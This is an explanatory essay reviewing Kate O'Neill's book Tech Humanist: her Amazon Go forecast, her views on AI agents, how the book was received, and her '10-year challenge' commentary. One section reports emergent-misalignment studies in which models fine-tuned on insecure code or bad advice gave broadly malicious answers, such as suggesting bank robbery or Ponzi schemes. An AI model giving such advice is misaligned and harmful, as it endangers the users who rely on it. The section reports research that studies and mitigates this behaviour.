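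O'Neill's forecast was wrong. Her cultural claim remains untested because it depended on most shops working like Amazon Go, which never happened. Fifteen shops could hardly have stopped people across a country from helping each other, and their closing is weak evidence of what 2,000 might have done. According to the notes for a podcast by Wilser, *How to Make Human-First Tech Decisions, w/ Tech Humanist Kate O'Neill*, she still uses the example, now to illustrate how small design constraints can change behavior over time. The example would be more accurate as a warning about what could have happened.

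The closures do not ease the general concern about absurdity at scale, because Amazon gave commercial reasons for them and did not mention the rule about helping. If the stores had made enough money, Amazon could have opened many more with the rule still in place.

### Questions for designers

O'Neill wants designers to think about scale before they launch anything. Mind the Product's *Designing Meaningful Human Experiences by Kate O'Neill* (2019) lists four questions she gave an audience of product managers: what the experience is for, how it will affect the brand at scale, how it will affect culture at scale, and what will happen if the product succeeds "beyond our wildest dreams."

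Just Walk Out, which Amazon sells to hospitals and uses in its own workplaces as of 2026, is a good test case. Amazon reports that it cut cafeteria waits at one hospital, BayCare's St. Joseph's, from 25 minutes to 3, and that more than 40 of its own North American warehouses use it in their breakrooms. The purpose is to let nurses spend their breaks eating rather than waiting. The risk to the brand falls largely on the hospital, because a nurse who gets a wrong bill will probably blame the cafeteria. As for culture, colleagues may chat in line, but that isn't a good reason to keep a 25-minute wait.

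The question about wild success is the most useful. If every workplace had the system, managers would know that lunch takes three minutes to buy, and some might shorten the break. The employer would then get the time the technology saved the worker. Anyone without a suitable way to pay might go hungry. Some hospitals let staff pay by swiping their badges, so an employer might learn what each of them eats. A hospital could address these problems cheaply in advance by guaranteeing the length of breaks, taking cash at one counter and keeping purchase records away from managers.

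A team can't learn from this question how likely any of these outcomes is. O'Neill imagined enormous success for Amazon Go, which never came. A team that gave every such possibility equal weight would launch nothing, so teams should also ask what harm a product would do if it were only moderately successful.

### Training a machine on one thing and getting another

Language models are a harder test of O'Neill's claim about encoding, because nobody writes out the rules the models follow. A company trains a model on an enormous amount of text and can then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a particular skill or manner.

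In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault could produce much broader misbehavior, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers whose code was vulnerable to attack. After the training, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

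Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on correct answers and others on incorrect ones, then tested them with 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behavior. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

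Few companies would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but they might do so by accident. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones, and a careless company is also more likely to miss them. It would have to miss many, though, since misalignment didn't appear until a quarter of the answers were wrong for health advice and three-quarters for code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in four smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on sound answers about the same subjects gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent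 of the time, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

These results fit poorly with O'Neill's claim that "machines are what we encode of ourselves." The researchers who trained the car model encoded bad advice about cars in that training, but nothing about bank robbery. A defender of O'Neill could reply that people had already encoded bank robbery in the text the model first learned from.

Good evidence supports this reply. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad training. The most influential one, which they call a "toxic persona," responds most strongly to passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it artificially made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it improved misaligned models. The researchers suggest that a model picks up many characters from the human writing it was originally trained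 on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice brings out the villains because villains would give such advice.

The origin is less clear than that suggests. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. But when they fine-tuned models on tidied-up but still human-written versions of such documents, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. Question-and-answer versions written by a language model produced more misalignment, though even in the most effective runs only about one answer in ten was misaligned. The researchers could not tell whether the format or the machine's phrasing made the difference, and they did not have the models' original training data.

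*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another cause. After a model was trained on insecure code, its internal activity varied less when the researchers asked it to adopt different personas. If this loss of variation contributes to the misbehavior, some of it may be damage from fine-tuning, which is hard to describe as a value anyone encoded.

Even if the defender is right about the villains, "ourselves" now has to include everyone whose writing reached the training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model didn't choose that writing, so telling it to encode its best self is not enough, but it can still check the result. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona grew stronger when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. They also found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost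 eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. So training on good examples can greatly reduce misalignment, provided the company has noticed the problem.

### O'Neill on AI agents

O'Neill's recent writing takes this need for checking more seriously. In KO Insights' *What Is Agentic AI?*, she defines agentic AI as any system that makes at least one decision without direct human involvement, and describes a shift "from tools we control to systems we guide." She asks whether a thermostat that adjusts itself to learned patterns has agency, and by her very broad definition it seems to. Her other examples are more demanding, such as a system that reroutes shipments when the weather changes.

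In KO Insights' *Agentic AI*, a post from 2025 or later, O'Neill advises companies that deploy an agent to decide which actions it may take, when a person must review them, how to detect "drift from intended behavior," and who is accountable when something goes wrong. The question about drift is an important addition to her earlier slogan because it accounts for a machine doing something its makers never intended. These questions are easier to act on than a question about culture. For example, a shop could let an agent issue refunds of up to $50, require a manager's approval above that, and have someone read a sample of its decisions every week.

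O'Neill says in the same post that the core ethical problem with agents is power, and asks who controls them. She thinks they affect workers unevenly. At the cosmetics chain Sephora, she writes, an AI tool for virtual makeup try-ons helps customer-facing advisors, while similar systems eliminate jobs in warehouses and call centers. She therefore asks leaders whether a system enhances people's abilities or merely replaces them, and whether they have considered its effects beyond the jobs that customers can see. She raised the same question about Amazon Go's cashiers, and it doesn't depend on a forecast about retail.

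O'Neill's language sometimes works against her concern with accountability. The notes for her 2025 interview on AI and the Future of Work list as a topic why people project intelligence and agency onto AI tools. Yet in the KO Insights post, she writes that agentic AI "acts with purpose and reason." A customer who believes that may blame the agent for wrongly refusing a refund instead of asking which manager let it refuse refunds without review.

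## How business readers and writers on technology ethics received the book

*Tech Humanist* got a friendly response from business audiences, but few people reviewed it. O'Neill was giving talks on its subject before it came out and has published other books since, so interest in her is often hard to separate from interest in this book.

### Endorsements, reviews and ratings

The warmest comments appear in the book guide from O'Neill's own firm. The business writer Dorie Clark calls the book a "must-read" that is "hard to put down." Jeanette Bronée, who speaks on self-care at work, says it shows people how to stay human while enjoying new technology. A publisher prints only praise, so these comments are little evidence of what ordinary readers thought.

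Gary Matsushita, a vice president of the Computer History Museum, writes that the idea of building our best ethics into future technology has "resonated deeply" in the museum's plans for what it will present and debate. But he got the idea from O'Neill's earlier manifesto, which made him think she should write a book, and he doesn't name an exhibit or event that changed because of the idea.

*Tech Humanist Shows How to Make Technology Better* is the main independent review, which the website Small Business Trends published and a blog reposted in March 2020. The reviewer liked the recent examples, the attention to ethics and O'Neill's use of "they" for a single person, and recommended the book to business leaders who want to think about values. The only limit the reviewer mentions is that the book doesn't go deeply into programming, which is hardly a fault in a book for executives.

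The review is less useful as a test of O'Neill's argument. The reviewer quotes her on cashiers and inequality without discussing what a company should do about either, and treats her discussion of Jack Dorsey's testimony to Congress as a sign of thorough research. Dorsey testified in September 2018, the month the book came out, so including him mainly shows that O'Neill was following the news until shortly before publication. The quotations also need care, since one urges companies to become "more agile with data common," where "common" appears to be a dictation error for "comma."

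In April 2026, the book had 15 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of about 3.9 out of five stars. Six readers gave it five stars, four gave it four, three gave it three, one gave it two, and one gave it one. Even if these 15 were a random sample of the book's readers, the usual margin of error would put the true average anywhere between about 3.2 and 4.6. They aren't a random sample, because they chose to rate the book.

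Only one of them wrote a review, in January 2019, calling the book a "long self-indulgent monologue" about things that are already happening and suggesting that O'Neill wrote it for "old CEOs that are stuck in the 80s." The objection that these things are already happening would be serious if the book were mainly a forecast. But O'Neill's main claim is about what companies ought to do, and a company that is already automating needs that advice more than one that isn't. The two reviewers agree that the book suits managers rather than specialists, but disagree about whether such managers still need it.

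### Invitations to speak

Companies paid O'Neill to speak about human-centric technology before the book came out. In a post about her year (KO Insights, 2018), she mentions keynotes for the staffing company Kelly Services in April and for Cisco in May. She is encouraged that so many companies have "signed on" to human-centric digital transformation by hiring her. But hiring someone to speak for an hour commits a company to very little. It would be more impressive if one of them had dropped or redesigned a project afterward.

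Among the podcasts, Leading Learning, which serves organizations that sell training and education, engaged with the book most closely. The host quoted its line about strategic purpose. She noted that O'Neill doesn't apply her idea of meaning to learning, and applied it herself by suggesting that people learn a skill when it comes to mean something to them. The episode also includes a question for listeners about whether they think too much about "learner experience" and too little about the whole person. The host's use of the book's ideas in her own field is better evidence of influence than praise would be.

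Podcast hosts have been less inclined to argue with O'Neill. In the notes for its episode *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, Pondering AI says that she "illustrates why meaning is the core of what makes us human," the premise for which she offers the least evidence.

In 2019 O'Neill gave a keynote at a London conference for product managers. Mind the Product's summary covers many of the book's themes without naming the book. It also overstates her Amazon Go example, which was about an instruction in the app. In the summary, the store's design means people "can't help others get their groceries from the shelves," although they could if they were willing to pay for the groceries.

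ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, chose O'Neill to close its North American conference in May 2022. It called *Tech Humanist* her latest book, although she had published *A Future So Bright* in 2021. ISACA probably used an old biography, since London Speaker Bureau Asia describes her in almost the same words, so the error may not mean that people still associated her with the older book.

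### The "10-year challenge"

O'Neill reached a much larger audience with a tweet in January 2019, when millions of people on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were posting a current photograph of themselves beside one from ten years earlier. In the tweet, which she called "semi-sarcastic", she wondered how technology companies might use the pictures to train facial recognition software. More than 20,000 people liked it, according to The Journal's *Is there a dark side to the 10-Year Challenge meme?*, and she developed the idea in an article for *Wired*.

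O'Neill's argument depended on how neatly people had arranged the pictures. Software that learns how faces age needs photographs of the same person at known times. Facebook already had plenty of old photographs, but people often upload them out of order and years after taking them. The challenge got people to pair and label pictures taken a fixed interval apart. O'Neill thought such data could help find missing children, target advertisements, or let insurers charge more to people who seemed to be aging fast.

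Facebook replied that it had not started the challenge, that the photographs were already on its site and that it gained nothing from them. Who started it doesn't matter much, because the pictures would be equally useful either way. O'Neill answered the second point, which is better, in an NPR interview reported by GBH (2019), saying that participants were checking and sorting the data themselves. That would have helped an outsider more than Facebook, which already had years of uploads and tags.

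None of this shows that anyone used the photographs. CBS News' *Is the "10 Year Challenge" on Facebook a privacy scheme* noted that there was no evidence that insurers were doing what O'Neill feared. The Irish technology commentator Andy O'Donoghue told The Journal that her idea was a "solid basis for research," but said of the dots people could connect, "maybe it's just a dotted line."

The coverage gave the book little attention. Fortune (2019) called the *Wired* article "a thoughtful commentary," but CBS News and GBH did not mention *Tech Humanist*, and The Journal credited O'Neill with two books without naming either. Fox 32 Chicago's *Is Facebook's '10 Year Challenge' meme a creepy facial recognition gambit?* named *Tech Humanist* only to identify O'Neill.

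The article and the book share the idea that data is about people, but differ on who should protect it. In the article, O'Neill advises users to be careful about what they post, while in the book she asks executives to change how their companies work. The article does not convey that she wants companies to align their goals with human welfare. She came closer to saying this on NPR, where she also called for new regulation to hold companies accountable for how they use data.

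In April, Denise Howell invited O'Neill onto TWiT's podcast *Triangulation 392* (2019) to discuss her new book. They also talked about the viral tweets and about reports that IBM had trained facial recognition software on people's Flickr photographs without telling them. Howell might have invited her for the book alone, but the tweets probably helped, which makes it hard to separate interest in the book from interest in the tweets.

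### Recognition from Thinkers50

Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers every two years, has also recognized O'Neill. Her Goodreads biography says that she made its 2020 Radar, which it calls "a global ranking of top management thinkers." That description is overstated, since Boston University's *Digital Business Institute Fellow Gerry Tsoukalas Named One of the Most Influential* describes the Radar as a list of 30 emerging thinkers that appears each January. *Tech Humanist* was O'Neill's most recent book at the time and may well have helped her make the list, but the *Wired* article may have helped too.

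In November 2025 Thinkers50 included O'Neill in its main ranking, among the thinkers it lists without numbers below the top ten. Her entry describes her only as "The 'Tech Humanist.'" Four of the ranking's ten criteria concern the quality and relevance of a thinker's ideas, and six concern visibility, including media coverage and popularity as a speaker. Thinkers50 does not disclose how it weights the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much O'Neill's place depends on her arguments.

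Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards* put O'Neill on the 2025 shortlist for digital thinking. It is hard to say how much *Tech Humanist*, then seven years old, contributed to this. Thinkers50 considers long-term performance as well as the previous two years, so the book could have counted, but O'Neill also published *What Matters Next* that year.

The world of management speaking is also fairly small. Dorie Clark, who endorsed the book, is on the same list. London Speaker Bureau, which includes O'Neill among its Thinkers50 speakers, was the partner for a different Thinkers50 award in 2025 (Thinkers50 announcement, 2025). There is no sign that either connection affected O'Neill's place. But a speaker's popularity counts toward the ranking, which agencies then use to sell the speaker, so recognition is partly self-reinforcing.

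The ranking does suggest why business audiences found O'Neill easy to like. Paul Polman and Andrew Winston came first in 2025 with the idea of a "net positive" company, one that improves the well-being of everyone it touches and thrives as a result. This is close to O'Neill's business-human alignment, so executives could welcome her message without rejecting what leading management thinkers were telling them.

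### Technology ethics

Greg Epstein has interpreted O'Neill's view in the most detail among writers on technology ethics. He is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT and, according to Shelf Awareness' *Greg M. Epstein* (2024), was the first "ethicist in residence" at the news site TechCrunch. In *Tech Agnostic*, he argues that technology has become a religion, with unquestioned dogma, oppressive hierarchies and threats of apocalypse, and that it needs a reformation. He thinks tech humanism could help.

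Epstein compares O'Neill's tech humanism, which holds that people create technology, to nonreligious humanism, which holds that people created religion. He takes her to mean that technology does not create people. He says her approach "can be a lifeline" for her clients, who suspect that some of their technology is turning inhumane but, with profits to make, are unsure how to respond.

The comparison captures O'Neill's belief that people can change what they have made, but it works less well for people with little power over a technology. O'Neill could leave the Catholic Church when she stopped believing in it, but a warehouse worker would have to quit her job to escape the software that sets her shifts. The lifeline has the same limitation, since it is for the clients, who already have some power over the technology. Epstein names no client who used it, even though he had reason to be sympathetic,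 since he was looking for a humanism that would suit technology.

Epstein's link between O'Neill and nonreligious humanism also fits her life better than her book. He compares her loss of faith to that of his late mentor, Tom Ferrick, who had also wanted to believe in Catholicism. But the humanism in *Tech Humanist* requires only respect for human life, so a practicing Catholic could accept all of it.

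Epstein introduces O'Neill's definition of tech humanism with "in her book," but a photo caption names both *Tech Humanist* and *A Future So Bright*, so it isn't certain which one he used. *Tech Humanist* is more likely, because the definition explains its title and the publisher's description of it also mentions amplifying the values that people "encode."

In KO Insights' *Ethics in AI*, O'Neill calls the line between a tech humanist and a tech ethics professional "pretty thin." She says her emphasis has been on experience strategy, but she thinks ethics makes no sense in practice without attention to what people experience.

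The post supports her on this, perhaps too well, because many technology ethicists would agree with its advice and none of it depends on her idea of meaning. She advises companies to write clear ethical guidelines, explain how their algorithms work, test them for bias before use, consult a wide range of people and train staff in ethics. She also improves on her usual call for diverse teams by asking companies to involve representatives of the communities that a system will affect. This would give Amazon's cashiers a part in the discussion even if nobody on the design team had ever worked a till.

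A company hires an experience strategist to make a product better, whereas an ethicist may have to say that the product shouldn't exist. O'Neill has moved toward the ethicist's role with her recent advice that companies publish which uses they will refuse to support.

Scholars seem to have paid the book little attention. A general web search turns up no long critical review and no academic work that cites it, though such searches miss many footnotes and a citation index might list some citations. The *Guardian* essay on "tech humanism" was about another group. Academics do discuss similar worries under the name "digital humanism." Prem (2024) explains in *Principles of digital humanism* that it grew out of serious concern about how digitization affects people and society. A researcher in that field would be well placed to ask whether O'Neill is right that people carry habits from automated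 shops into the rest of their lives, which her podcast hosts and reviewers have mostly not discussed.
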